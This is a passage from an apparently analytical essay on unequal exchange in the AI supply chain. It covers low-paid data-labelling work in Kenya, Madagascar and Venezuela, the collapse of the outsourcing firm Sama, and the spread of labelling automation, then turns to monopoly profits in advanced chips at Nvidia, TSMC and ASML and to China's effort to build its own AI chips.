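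Embodied labour is hard to count when a worker produces goods and AI training data at the same time. Dilip Kumar Yadav earns 19,400 rupees a month making shoes for Nike and Adidas, and another 300 rupees a day for wearing a headset that records his work. Nobody has a rule for dividing his hours between the shoes and the video.

### The intermediary that lost its customer

Labelling for chatbots and social media more often passes through an outsourcing company with offices and employees. The best documented is Sama, which is headquartered in San Francisco and did most of its work in Nairobi. Outsource Accelerator reports that OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for each worker, while the workers earned $1.50 to $2. That contract ended years ago, and newer records show only what workers earn, not what clients pay.

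Fairwork (2025), an Oxford-based project that scores employers, found that Sama raised its minimum pay in Kenya to 30,805 shillings a month ($238) in August 2025. At 40 hours a week, that is about $1.40 an hour, which is below the pay range on the old OpenAI contract. Sama said it used a living-wage method to set the figure, but it left workers' dependants out of the cost of food. Workers also told Fairwork that they redid rejected tasks and attended compulsory meetings without pay, and Sama then changed its overtime policy. Sama's score fell from 5 out of 10 in 2023 to 3. Sama had refused to give Fairwork access to its offices or let it survey all staff, so the findings are based on 32 workers whom Fairwork found through unions, researchers and social media.

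WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* describes a Kenyan survey in which women earned about 21,850 shillings (roughly $170) a month from their main platform or employer and men about 26,100 (roughly $200). Two in ten of the men and none of the women earned as much as WageIndicator estimates self-employed data workers need to live on. Some workers hold several jobs. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, who labelled pornography for eight hours a day and then worked a second job as the human behind AI sex chatbots. He now helps to run the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay and an end to strict non-disclosure agreements.

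As of October 2025, Sama gave no one in East Africa a permanent contract. It matched the length of contracts to the length of client projects, which Fairwork considered an improvement on the short rolling contracts it had found two years earlier. But this also meant that a client in California could end a job in Nairobi by ending a project. In April 2026, Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 staff in Nairobi after trying and failing to keep Meta's work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). That was about a third of its Kenyan workforce. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reported that Sama still planned to carry on with annotation and model evaluation. By November it was selling off its assets, according to Perrigo (2026), who had seen the letter to its creditors (*Former Meta and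 OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*).

Larger intermediaries are also dependent on their buyers, because a buyer with many suppliers can drop one in a week. OpenAI began phasing out its work with the American labelling company Scale AI in June 2025, days after Meta invested billions in Scale and hired its founder. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that Scale had met only a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs (*OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*, 2025).

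Sama's collapse suggests that surplus does not collect with the intermediary. The company charged OpenAI at least six times what its workers received, and still failed. By Arrighi and Drangel's definition, running a labelling office seems to be a peripheral activity even for the owners.

### Does low pay reflect low output?

None of the main field studies compared the output of workers in rich and poor countries on the same task, but they do contain evidence on why output differs and what else the workers could be doing.

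The largest set of survey data comes from a group of sociologists based in France. *Where does AI come from?* draws on 908 questionnaires from users of a French platform, 294 from data workers in Madagascar and 2,428 from workers in Spain and Latin America, along with interviews with more than 350 people between 2018 and 2022. The same team's four-country study, *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues, 2024), added 477 questionnaires from Brazil. The samples are not random and the methods varied by country, so the studies are more reliable on how the work is organised than on exact pay gaps.

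Data work is organised very differently in each country. French workers mostly do small tasks alone at home, usually on top of another job. In Madagascar, where home internet is expensive, small companies with offices employ graduates to fill orders from French clients. Venezuelans work directly for international platforms, often full time. The researchers found that simple, high-volume work such as recording voices goes to open platforms, while companies send confidential or difficult work to firms they know. Some of the confidential work consists of standing in for AI. For example, staff on the outskirts of Madagascar's capital watched feeds from "smart" cameras in French shops and raised the shoplifting alarms that the software was supposed to raise.

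A single task can pass through several companies. One French worker checked whether a voice assistant had understood its users. The customer was an American technology company, which used a Chinese platform. The platform advertised the job on a Japanese website, recruited through a Spanish subcontractor and left daily management to a contractor in Italy.

Venezuelans had the worst-paid work. They earned $0.50 to $1.50 for solving a thousand captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. At ten seconds per captcha, that is 18 to 54 cents an hour. One platform limited Venezuelans to a tenth of the tasks in its international projects, partly because it considered their work poor. The researchers attributed the errors to power cuts, slow connections and old computers. More than half of the Venezuelans they surveyed had university degrees. Conditions are similar in Cameroon. Le Monde diplomatique's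 *KI-proletarene i Kamerun* (2026) describes a student who annotates data at night in an internet café that an old generator keeps online during blackouts.

At least part of the gap in output is real, so any fair estimate of unequal exchange has to allow for it. But that part comes from the workers' surroundings, and better pay would reduce it by letting them buy better computers. Many Venezuelans also believed that platforms paid them less than Colombians for identical tasks. If proven, this would be the best evidence yet of unequal exchange in this market, because the job and the buyer would be the same. The researchers report it only as a belief, however.

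What workers could earn elsewhere matters as much. Casilli and colleagues found that platform work in hard currency paid Venezuelans more than local jobs did. Madagascar's data companies paid about as much as other local outsourcing firms, and more than informal work did. Like the garment wages in Bangladesh, both findings are consistent with the trade economist's view as well as Emmanuel's. They fit less well with the claim that buyers hold wages below what workers could get elsewhere. But Malagasy firms that negotiated large contracts had a little leverage and their workers' pay was steadier, which is one sign that bargaining power matters.

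Data workers in Kenya may earn less than the national average. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) uses a questionnaire designed with the African Content Moderators Union. Of the 58 people who answered the question on pay, 47 had earned $500 a month or less, against average earnings in Kenya of $590. Three in five regularly worked more than eight hours a day. But the union circulated the questionnaire, and several of its officers, former employees of the companies concerned, are co-authors. Of the 81 respondents, 67 had no job at the time and only three had done labelling but no content moderation. The results are useful for understanding the grievances of a group in dispute with its employers, but they are weak evidence of average pay.

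Pidoux and colleagues also mapped 17 outsourcing companies operating across 43 African countries. Six have their headquarters in Africa, so the owners as well as the workers are sometimes African. The map's headcounts are not credible. It lists more than three million employees for one firm, and the 410,000 it lists for Teleperformance Nigeria must be the parent company's worldwide figure.

*Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026) comes closest to comparing pay for the same work. The Aapti Institute wrote it for GIZ, the German development agency, using desk research, interviews and consultations in Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia. American contractors earned about $15 an hour for work on ChatGPT, while Kenyans doing similar work earned less than $2. The figures date from 2023 and "similar" is imprecise, but Americans would have had to work more than seven times as fast for productivity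 to explain the whole gap. That seems unlikely for reading and labelling text, because slow computers delay a reader much less than someone drawing outlines on video. Labelling companies also often demand 98 or 99 per cent accuracy, which leaves little room for differences in quality.

The evidence therefore supports an imbalance in hours after allowing for output, at least on that contract, but it does not show whether the cause is the buyers' power or Kenya's poverty. GIZ reports conditions that directly weaken workers' bargaining position, such as contracts that expire just before employees qualify for benefits. A bill in Kenya's parliament would also protect foreign technology companies from liability for how their contractors treat staff. If wages rose where governments banned such practices, that would be evidence that the cause is the buyers' power.

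### Is it colonialism again?

Many workers and campaigners compare data labour to colonialism. At a Data Labelers Association meeting in Nairobi, a speaker likened today's technology companies to the Imperial British East Africa Company. Pidoux and colleagues write of "digital apartheid", and GIZ describes colonial patterns that persist.

Casilli and colleagues looked for data work that follows former colonial ties and found it only in some places. Workers in French-speaking Africa who serve French AI companies fit the pattern closely, but the dependencies the researchers describe are "not straightforward reproductions" of imperial rule. Venezuela was a Spanish colony, and its data workers mainly serve clients in the United States. African firms have begun to work for China, often through the Gulf. Even inside France, some 260,000 people had taken part in platform data work by 2019, and more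 than one in five of those surveyed lived below the poverty line. AI companies look for people with few alternatives, and colonial history is only one reason people lack them.

*Where does AI come from?* concludes that Malagasy workers with employment contracts and French workers without them were both cut off from the profits of the companies that used their work, because those companies had outsourced it. Reclassifying freelancers as employees would not change that, since the contractor would still be their employer. The researchers recommend laws like the French one that makes large companies accountable for labour conditions throughout their supply chains.

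### China's labelling stays at home

American companies send much of their data labelling abroad. Wu, Muldoon and Xia (2025) found in *Global data empires* that Chinese developers keep most of theirs in China, much of it in poorer inland provinces. China's factories also keep most of their robot-training video for domestic use.

The division between a rich centre that commissions the work and a poor region that does it can therefore exist within one country. The income gap is smaller within China, though. Income per head in Beijing is about four times that in Gansu, one of the poorest provinces, while income per head in the United States is around forty times Kenya's. Chinese labellers can also move to the coast, although the country limits where migrants may settle and draw benefits. And the Chinese government can tax the AI companies and spend some of the proceeds in Gansu, whereas Kenya's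 government cannot tax Meta in the same way to support its labellers.

Some of China's data labelling is done abroad. The French-based researchers interviewed managers of Egyptian firms that work for Chinese companies, including one whose staff in Cairo check the output of Chinese face-recognition cameras. An Indian start-up that sells factory footage lists leading Chinese robotics laboratories among its clients. If Chinese wages keep rising, Chinese developers may send more of this work abroad, as American developers do.

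### How large could the transfer be?

Multiplying the hours of data labour by the wage gap gives a rough estimate of unequal exchange. If one million people in low-wage countries each work 2,000 hours a year at $2 an hour, and the same work would cost $20 an hour in the United States, the $18 gap adds up to $36 billion a year. The headcount is an assumption, because nobody has a reliable count, and the result is also sensitive to the hours and wages used.

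| Assumption | Annual transfer |
|---|---|
| One million workers, $18 gap | $36 billion |
| American wage of $15 instead of $20 | $26 billion |
| Low-wage workers produce half as much per hour | $16 billion |
| Five million workers | $180 billion |

The widely repeated claim that there are 150 to 430 million data labourers almost certainly comes from a 2023 World Bank report, *Working Without Borders*. The report estimated that 154 to 435 million people do online gig work of any kind, including design, programming and translation. Casilli and colleagues give a figure of 163 million for data workers and freelancers together, citing a 2021 study by Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany. That study counted registered profiles, and only about 19 million of them had ever obtained any work.

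The claim also cannot be true of full-time labellers. At $2 an hour, 150 million of them would cost $600 billion a year, nearly as much as the roughly $670 billion that big American technology companies are spending on compute in 2026. Registrations also overstate how much work is done. The German platform Clickworker had 4.5 million registered workers when Casilli and colleagues wrote. If each worked an hour a week, they would do the work of fewer than 120,000 full-time staff.

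A transfer of $36 billion is a little over 5 per cent of the same $670 billion. The two billion hours that a million workers put in are about a quarter of one per cent of the 826 billion hours that Hickel and colleagues calculated for all trade between South and North. Like their valuation, the $36 billion is not a sum that anyone receives. Intermediaries and developers share the actual saving, as do users, depending on the price of models.

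Low pay for labellers therefore does not fund the AI boom, and it can explain at most a small part of the industry's profits. Workers can use the same figures to argue for higher pay. Doubling the pay of a million people from $2 to $4 an hour would cost $4 billion a year, about two days' worth of the compute budget. Developers do not pay this because they can easily replace any one supplier, even though they could hardly do without labelled data altogether.

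### Expert labelling moves to rich countries

As chatbots improved, developers needed fewer people to identify rude messages and more who could judge an answer in chemistry or law. AFP (2025) found Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI, offering $30 to $50 an hour for biologists, speakers of Malaysian Malay and people who could discuss computer code in Spanish. By December 2026 advertised pay ranged much more widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which gathers rates from the platforms' job boards, lists work in law, medicine and finance for American residents at $24 to $300 an hour.

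The same site's listings, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, had a median rate of $50 an hour on 5 December, but only 18 per cent of the roles were open worldwide. Some restrictions make sense, since a question about American tax law needs someone who knows it. But Emmanuel's wage gap depends on workers being unable to cross borders, and online work would let a doctor in Nairobi grade medical answers from home without crossing one, unless the job required her to live in another country.

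Advertised rates also make this work look better paid than it is. The site covers platforms with public listings, so it has little information on outsourcing offices, and the rates exclude idle time. American data workers who spoke to the Communications Workers of America for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* complained of low wages, unpaid training, waiting for tasks and a lack of benefits. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) says the better-paid workforce includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees who cannot find jobs. These workers have few alternatives by American standards, but they still earn many times what Sama paid.

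Expert labelling is a core activity by Wallerstein's 1974 test, which looks at wages, but probably not by Arrighi and Drangel's. A physician who charges $200 an hour to check a model's answers earns roughly what physicians earn elsewhere and has no monopoly power over the AI company. The physician's high pay reflects the other jobs available to physicians, just as labellers' low pay in Nairobi reflects the other jobs available to them. Under either test, the growing and better-paid part of the work is going to people who live outside poorer countries. The main exception is language work, because developers that want their models to work in Malay or Swahili need fluent speakers, few of whom live in California.

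### Replacing the labellers

AI also does some of the labelling. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text annotation tasks*, had the chatbot and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform classify tweets and news articles by topic, stance and similar features. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average and cost less than $0.003 per label, about a thirtieth of the human price. Even a Kenyan worker on $2 an hour who labelled one text every ten seconds would cost more than half a cent per label, nearly twice as much as ChatGPT. Models have become far more capable since. Developers also use them to judge other models' answers, a job that only people used to do.

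GIZ argues that synthetic data still need people to validate them. This is compatible with the shift to experts, since each model may need fewer hours of human work from more qualified people. That would do little for workers who draw boxes around pedestrians. In India, the people who film their own hands are helping to build machines that may do their jobs, and the experts whom 凤凰网 cites expect the trade to last about ten years.

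The larger risk is to ordinary outsourcing. Data companies in Madagascar and Egypt grew out of call centres and back offices, and many still sell those services alongside labelling. The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.8 million people in 2024 and earned around $38 billion, according to its trade association. If it lost a tenth of that revenue to AI, the loss would be about $3.8 billion a year, almost as much as a million full-time labellers earn at $2 an hour.

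Evidence that automation is replacing these workers is still thin. Sama's end does not show it, since the company lost a customer and blamed lawsuits. The best-known study of AI in a call centre, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as their employer introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained most. But that assistant advised a human, while newer systems can handle many conversations alone. Even a tool that only helps agents reduces the number needed, unless demand for support grows.

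### Exploited or excluded?

A country that loses this work suffers a different harm from one whose workers are paid too little for it. In *Class Counts* (1997), the American sociologist Erik Olin Wright distinguished the two by asking whether the richer group needs the poorer one. Exploiters depend on the effort of the people they exploit and would be worse off if those people disappeared. A rich group that only shuts the poor out of something valuable would lose nothing. Rathore's case could be exploitation because her footage is worth money to robot makers, but they will not need her once the robots can sort plastic.

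The usual measure of unequal exchange is misleading when AI replaces data workers. If AI replaced all one million labellers in the earlier estimate, two billion hours of low-paid work would drop out of the trade figures and the $36 billion transfer would fall to zero. Hickel and colleagues' method would show a smaller imbalance between South and North, even though the workers would have lost $4 billion in wages from jobs they had preferred to the local alternatives.

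Automating data labelling would not make trade in AI equal either. Kenyan firms would still buy access to models, and Kenya would have to earn the dollars by selling something else, such as tea. If a few companies could charge monopoly prices for those models, labour would still flow out of Kenya, with no labelling income coming in. World-systems theorists who concentrate on the low pay of data workers risk missing that automation would leave poorer countries as customers of the AI industry while removing one of the few ways they had to sell to it.

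Wages and hours do not capture another loss to data workers. A factory that loses a seamstress needs someone else's labour to make the next shirt, whereas a labeller's judgement stays in the trained model and remains useful after the labeller has left. Data workers are paid once, by the hour or the task, for something that may earn money for years. Royalties or a share in the dataset would address this, but a higher hourly rate would do so only partly.

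The remedies can conflict. A union that doubles Kenyan pay corrects an unequal bargain, but it also gives the buyer a stronger reason to automate the work or move it to Cameroon. The risk is greatest for simple labelling, which a machine could already do more cheaply than a $2-an-hour worker in 2023. It is smaller where developers need particular languages or local knowledge, which is also where workers have the most bargaining power. Kenya's government is instead focusing on the number of jobs. President Ruto has promised a million in IT-enabled services, in the same kinds of office work that AI companies are trying to automate.

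## Advanced chips: who earns the monopoly profit

In the three months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion on sales of $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Cheap data labour is far too small to explain a profit this large, and monopoly is a more likely explanation. World-systems theory predicts that margins will be highest at the stages few firms can perform. This is easiest to check in the hardware part of the AI supply chain, because most of the companies there publish their accounts.

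### Why so few companies can do the work

| Stage | Main companies | Share of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | Synopsys and Cadence (United States), Siemens (Germany) | About three quarters in 2024 |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | All of it |
| AI chip design | Nvidia (United States) | 80–95% of the top end |
| AI chip fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% |
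| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Nearly all; SK Hynix over half in 2025 |
| Routine assembly and testing | Many, in Asia above all | No dominant firm |

A current Nvidia chip has more than 200 billion transistors, far too many to place by hand, so engineers use design software that turns a description of what the chip should do into a pattern a factory can print. The software must match the properties of each factory's process, so its makers work with TSMC for years before a new process becomes available. Customers rarely switch software, because an error can ruin a design that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

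Competitors struggle to match ASML because its best machines are physically difficult to build. They print with light that has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the older kind. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines work in a vacuum and steer the beam with extremely smooth mirrors made by the German company Zeiss. Development took about two decades. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in ASML and paid for part of its research. A factory that has only the older machines can still print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but that is slower and costs more.

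An advanced factory costs tens of billions of dollars, yet money is only part of the difficulty in fabrication. The other part is yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. In the simplest model,

Y = e^(−DA)

where Y is the yield, D the number of defects per square centimetre and A the area of the chip. Suppose an experienced factory has 0.1 defects per square centimetre and a newcomer has 0.3. For a phone processor of one square centimetre, the yields are 90 and 74 per cent. For an AI chip of eight square centimetres, which is close to the largest that the machines can print, they are 45 and 9 per cent. The experienced factory gets five times as many working AI chips from the same wafers. Real factories do better than this by switching off the faulty parts of a chip and selling the rest, but large chips still penalise inexperience far more than small ones.

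China's largest contract chip maker, SMIC, has had this problem. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes poor yields on its most advanced process, and says SMIC gave little of its capacity to Huawei's large AI chips because small phone processors were better business. Chip makers learn to reduce defects by producing more chips, so TSMC's market share partly sustains itself.

High-bandwidth memory consists of thin memory chips stacked and connected vertically, and one bad layer can spoil a stack. If each of twelve layers succeeds 99 per cent of the time, 89 per cent of the stacks work, but at 95 per cent per layer only 54 per cent do. The research group Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia will take 52 per cent of the world's supply of this memory in 2026. Nvidia is still reducing the memory specifications of next year's flagship chip because memory has become scarce and expensive,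 so its suppliers evidently have some power over their largest customer.

Packaging used to be a relatively simple part of chipmaking, but for AI chips the packager has to set processors and memory side by side on a piece of silicon packed with tiny wires. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large processors and eight stacks of memory this way. One fault can waste all ten parts, so each added part makes a mistake more expensive. TSMC does most of this work itself, while many other firms compete to cut, wire and seal ordinary chips.

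The main barrier to competing in chip design is software. Developers have written AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, since 2007, and moving them to another company's chips takes time and often makes them slower. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, but they can afford to write their own software.

### Margins along the chain

Gross margin is the share of sales left after the direct costs of making the product. Operating margin also deducts research, administration and selling costs, so it is the better measure of surplus. The companies' annual reports for 2024 allow a comparison of margins for the same year (Nvidia's financial year ended in January 2025).

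| Company | Main stage | Gross margin | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (United States) | Chip design | 75% | 62% |
| TSMC (Taiwan) | Fabrication, advanced packaging | 56% | 46% |
| ASML (Netherlands) | Lithography machines | 51% | 32% |
| SK Hynix (South Korea) | Memory | 48% | 35% |
| ASE (Taiwan) | Packaging and testing | 16% | 7% |
| Amkor (United States) | Packaging and testing | 15% | 7% |

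TSMC's operating margin is almost seven times ASE's, although both companies are Taiwanese. Amkor, an American company, earns almost the same margins as ASE. This pattern fits Arrighi and Drangel's decision to classify activities, rather than countries, as core or peripheral. ASE's figures include a business that assembles electronic devices, which lowers its average margin somewhat.

High margins on sales do not by themselves disprove Emmanuel's premise that profit rates even out, because the premise concerns the return on capital, and a chip factory needs a great deal of capital. But returns differ too, with TSMC earning about 30 per cent on its shareholders' equity in 2024 and Amkor about 9 per cent. Investors can buy shares in either company, but for competition to bring the two rates together they would have to build a second TSMC, which they cannot easily do.

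Among the profitable stages, Nvidia earns far more than its suppliers. Its gross margin in the quarter to October 2026 was 74.8 per cent, so everything it sold cost about $29 billion to make, including fabrication, memory, packaging and server assembly. Even if all its suppliers had an operating margin of 40 per cent, they would have made less than $12 billion from Nvidia's orders, while Nvidia made $65 billion after tax. This estimate excludes suppliers' profits from other customers and the profits of ASML, which is paid by chip makers rather than by Nvidia.

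Nvidia's gross margin is almost what it was two years earlier, although its sales have more than tripled and rivals have been selling AI chips throughout. The margin may now be slipping, as Nvidia expects 71 to 72 per cent next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of its filing. The company also raised its purchase commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion, more than three years of production costs at the current rate. These orders give the suppliers secure income, and they reserve capacity that Nvidia's rivals might otherwise buy.

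Having few competitors does not guarantee profit, however. SK Hynix lost 24 cents on every dollar of sales in 2023, although three companies controlled its market. Memory makers tend to build factories at the same time, when prices are high, and cannot afford to leave them idle when demand drops. Intel, one of only three companies with the most advanced processor factories, lost almost $19 billion in 2024. An economist could therefore attribute much of the recent profit to a shortage that new factories will end, whereas world-systems theory predicts that the profit will last until rivals master the technology. A slump would help distinguish the two explanations. Memory prices should collapse again, as in 2023, but TSMC's margins should hold up if it has a true monopoly. In 2023, TSMC's gross margin was still about 54 per cent while SK Hynix made a loss, which supports the monopoly explanation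 for fabrication but not for memory.

### From assembly lines to fabrication

Taiwan and South Korea entered the chip industry much as Kenya entered AI, by supplying cheap labour for a step that American companies wanted to move abroad. *Assessing Core-Monopolization and the Possibilities for the Semi-Periphery* (Sharma, 2023) dates the start to 1963, when Fairchild, a Californian chip pioneer, began assembling chips in Hong Kong. Wages there were so low that Fairchild could hire qualified engineers to run the assembly lines, and the plant made about 120 million devices in its first year. Its competitors opened plants in Taiwan, South Korea, Malaysia and Singapore.

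Japan had taken a different path. Its electronics companies licensed American designs in the 1950s and made simple transistors for consumer goods, with the approval of both governments. By 1986 Japan had the largest share of the world chip market, mostly in memory, where careful manufacturing mattered more than clever design. By then South Korea was learning the same trade, largely from Japan. After the two countries normalised relations in 1965, Japanese companies subcontracted their labour-intensive work to Korea, and in 1974 Japan supplied almost 85 per cent of the technology that Korea's electronics industry acquired from others. The Japanese companies were moving out of those products and saw no threat, but by 1993 South Korea was taking the memory market from them.

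Sharma explains both successes as "promotion by invitation". Wallerstein used the term for the route that Ivory Coast and Kenya took by courting multinational companies, but in Sharma's version governments do the inviting. The United States wanted prosperous allies against communism, so it opened its market and let its companies share technology. Taiwan and South Korea were also small and rose as junior partners of the United States, so their success left the hierarchy largely unchanged.

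In the rival account, the governments of South Korea and Taiwan deserve the credit. Alice Amsden argued in *Asia's Next Giant* (1989) that South Korea lent companies money at low interest and demanded export results in return, cutting off those that failed. Robert Wade made a related argument about Taiwan in *Governing the Market* (1990). In 1976 a government institute in Taiwan bought a licence for a chip process from the American company RCA and sent engineers to the United States to learn it. The government put up almost half of TSMC's capital in 1987, when private investors at home were reluctant, and the Dutch company Philips contributed more than a quarter. South Korea's Samsung licensed a memory design from Micron in 1983 and kept building factories through years of losses.

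TSMC also had a new business idea, to make only other companies' designs and never compete with its customers. It grew along with the companies that design chips without making them. Their share of the industry's revenue rose from 7.6 per cent in 2000 to about a third in 2020, according to the World Trade Organization.

Sharma dismisses the state-led account in a sentence, but the same events support both readings. RCA and Micron were willing to sell, but people in Taipei and Seoul had to decide to buy and then to persist. Malaysia is a better test because it received the invitation and did less with it. It was friendly to the United States and had American chip assembly plants from the early 1970s. According to *NIMP 2030 and Semiconductors* (2024), by the regional economic monitoring body AMRO, Malaysia's economic complexity, a measure of how sophisticated its products are, climbed rapidly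 until 2000 and has barely improved since. Over the same period, chips rose from about 30 per cent of its electronics exports to 66 per cent. Malaysia has sold more chips without moving to a more profitable stage of making them.

Malaysia also had an industrial policy, so its record does not prove that good policy was enough elsewhere. One difference is that foreign companies owned most of the Malaysian plants and decided what to make in them, whereas TSMC and Samsung could choose to move into more advanced production. Access to foreign technology was probably necessary for Taiwan and South Korea, but it can't explain why they rose and Malaysia stalled. The term "invited" does not explain a country's success if scholars apply it only after the country has succeeded.

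### Can a large country follow?

Sharma mainly asks whether China and India could rise the same way. To answer this, Sharma traces who has made chips since the 1960s, adds industry figures for 2021, and compares the result with the history of cars. The study covers only these two industries and has no statistical test.

In 2021, American and European firms had 94 per cent of the market for design software and for the ready-made circuit designs that chip makers license. TSMC's plants in Taiwan made 92 per cent of the most advanced chips. China had 38 per cent of assembly, packaging and testing, and all other countries outside the core together had 12 per cent. These figures predate the AI boom and count Taiwan and South Korea as part of the core.

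Cars began as an American near-monopoly too. Ford's Model T had 60 per cent of the world market in 1921. Europe, Japan and the United States still made over 75 per cent of the world's cars in 1997, but only half by 2009. By 2019 China alone made more than a quarter. Sharma argues that the profits did not move with the factories, since the ten largest car companies all came from core countries. The chip industry should be even harder to enter, because patents protect much of the knowledge and each generation of chips needs costly new machinery, whereas a car plant can run for years with small upgrades.

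Sharma concludes that chips can't lift a large middle-ranking country into the core, because core governments will refuse it the technology and the cost of catching up grows every year. Even if China and India overcame both obstacles, they would be too big. Together they have more than a third of the world's people, while South Korea and Taiwan have less than 1 per cent. Paying Chinese and Indian workers core wages would mean either lower living standards in today's rich countries or much harsher exploitation of the remaining poor ones. Sharma thinks the most likely outcome is a small group of well-paid chip workers in a country that stays in the middle.

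The argument from population holds the world's output roughly fixed, as does Emmanuel's calculation of what it would cost to pay everyone American wages. But China's output would grow if its industries became more productive. The argument is also about whether China can become rich, which is a different question from whether Chinese companies can take a profitable stage of the chip industry.

The comparison with cars has aged badly. The Chinese company BYD sold more than four million vehicles in 2024, more than Honda or Nissan, largely because the shift to batteries made decades of experience with petrol engines less valuable. Sharma allows that a new technology developed outside the core could open the way but considers this extremely unlikely, even though it had already begun to happen in the car industry.

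India fits Sharma's account better. In 2022 the Indian mining group Vedanta and Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, planned a $20 billion plant, with generous state subsidies, to make a type of chip that TSMC was already producing in 2011. The partners struggled to find anyone willing to supply the technology, and the European chip maker they eventually found did not want to take a stake. Foxconn withdrew in July 2023. India has since approved a plant by the Tata group that will use technology from another Taiwanese company, Powerchip, so this project also depends on a foreign partner agreeing to share its technology.

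### China's chips

China is the harder test, because it has spent heavily for more than a decade to enter the advanced chip industry and the United States is trying to keep it out. In 2023, Sharma placed China generations behind at every stage. It had missed its own target of mass-producing 14-nanometre chips by 2020, and no large Chinese company made graphics processors, the type of chip from which Nvidia developed its AI chips.

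Three years later, China designs and makes its own AI chips in quantity. Huawei leads in design with its Ascend line, and SMIC now does much of the manufacturing. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. The newest, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia, or at most 6 per cent after allowing for error in the estimates.

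SMIC's densest process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects that without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC will stay at roughly half TSMC's density until at least 2030. Huawei is compensating by putting more silicon in each package and wiring thousands of chips into one system. It also shrank its processors from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably to raise the yield. With 0.3 defects per square centimetre, the formula above gives a yield of 14 per cent for the larger size and 30 per cent for the smaller.

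Memory is currently the tightest constraint on Chinese AI chip production. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign memory stacks before American restrictions took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026. Of this year's 1.5 million Ascend chips, only about 240,000 will have high-bandwidth memory made in China, while half will use slower memory. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei's output could reach 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, or 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

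The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is more pessimistic about Huawei, arguing that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. This fits only if the baseline is the chips Huawei could make with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, for which Epoch AI puts the 2026 gap with Nvidia at almost two hundred to one. A hundredfold increase in Huawei's actual output would take it well past Nvidia's.

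Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its computing capacity for Epoch AI from satellite photographs. They counted the cooling units on each building to work out how much heat these could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could draw. They then used Huawei's sales to infer which chips were installed. Their estimate was about 113,000 Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The comparison covers only these two sites, not the two countries' total capacity.

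Huawei's flagship data centre at Horinger also runs partly on products of the foreign monopolies that China is trying to escape. More than nine in ten of its chips are Ascend 910Cs, and Epoch AI reports that engineers who took one of these chips apart found a processor made by TSMC and memory from the Korean manufacturers. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the site is due to grow to 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028, when a fifth AI building opens with Ascend 950 chips. China trails the United States by much less in data centres than in AI chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data centres in China against 56 in the United States.

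On 1 December 2026 the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that, over two hours of operation, users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first word of an answer and then received about 138 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. DeepSeek chose the figures, and the chips had less work to do because it could reuse earlier computation for most of the text users sent. But the chips were serving paying customers, which is a more demanding test than a laboratory benchmark.

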